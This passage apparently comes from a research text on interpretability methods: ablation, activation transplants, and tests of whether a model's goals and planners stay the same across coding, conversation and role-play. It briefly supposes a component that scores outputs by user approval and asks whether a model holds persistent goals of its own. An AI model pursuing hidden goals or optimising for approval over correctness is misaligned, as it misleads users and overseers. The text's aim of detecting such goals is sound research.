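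The remedy is to compare only inputs that require the function. Researchers have to identify these inputs from their text, for example by looking for repeated names. If they instead selected inputs on which ablation has an effect of about 2, the selection itself would make the effects agree.

Researchers can also give the component the signal it lacks, as Merullo and colleagues did, or transplant activations between regimes. If a subspace carries the subject's number in both English and French, moving its plural state from an English sentence into a French one should make the French verb plural. Transplants are less informative for a single neuron, whose activation is one number. For the neuron that detects both song titles and dates, an activation of 2 has the same effect whichever input caused it, so a transplant would succeed even though the neuron has two purposes.

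To test whether a component has a general function, researchers can describe it using some kinds of input, then check whether the description predicts its responses and effects on a kind they did not use. Finding one description that fits all the inputs is weaker evidence, because any component's separate functions can be joined into one description, such as "songs or dates".

### Goals and planners in different contexts

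Suppose ablating a component changes which plan a model chooses in coding tasks but has no effect in casual conversation. The model may still have the same goals in both contexts, because casual conversation may not involve choosing between plans. To test whether its goals differ, researchers would have to compare coding tasks with conversations in which the model also chooses between plans.

A component can also have similar effects on different inputs while doing different jobs. For example, it might score code by correctness and letters by whether the user will like them. If users like correct code, the component will look as if it scores user approval in both contexts. As with the faulty tests discussed earlier, researchers need to test each context with choices where the best option differs between the possible goals, and keep the model's information about the options fixed.

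A planner can also stay the same while the goal changes. If the planner takes its goal from the prompt, researchers could test this by copying the representation of a goal from one context into another while leaving the available plans unchanged. If the planner does the same job in both contexts, the model should choose the plan that suits the copied goal. But this would not show that the model has a goal of its own that persists across contexts. If it does, the component that scores plans should rank the same options in the same order even when the prompts suggest different goals.

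The test should include long conversations and role-play, because short prompts alone would have missed the reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found.
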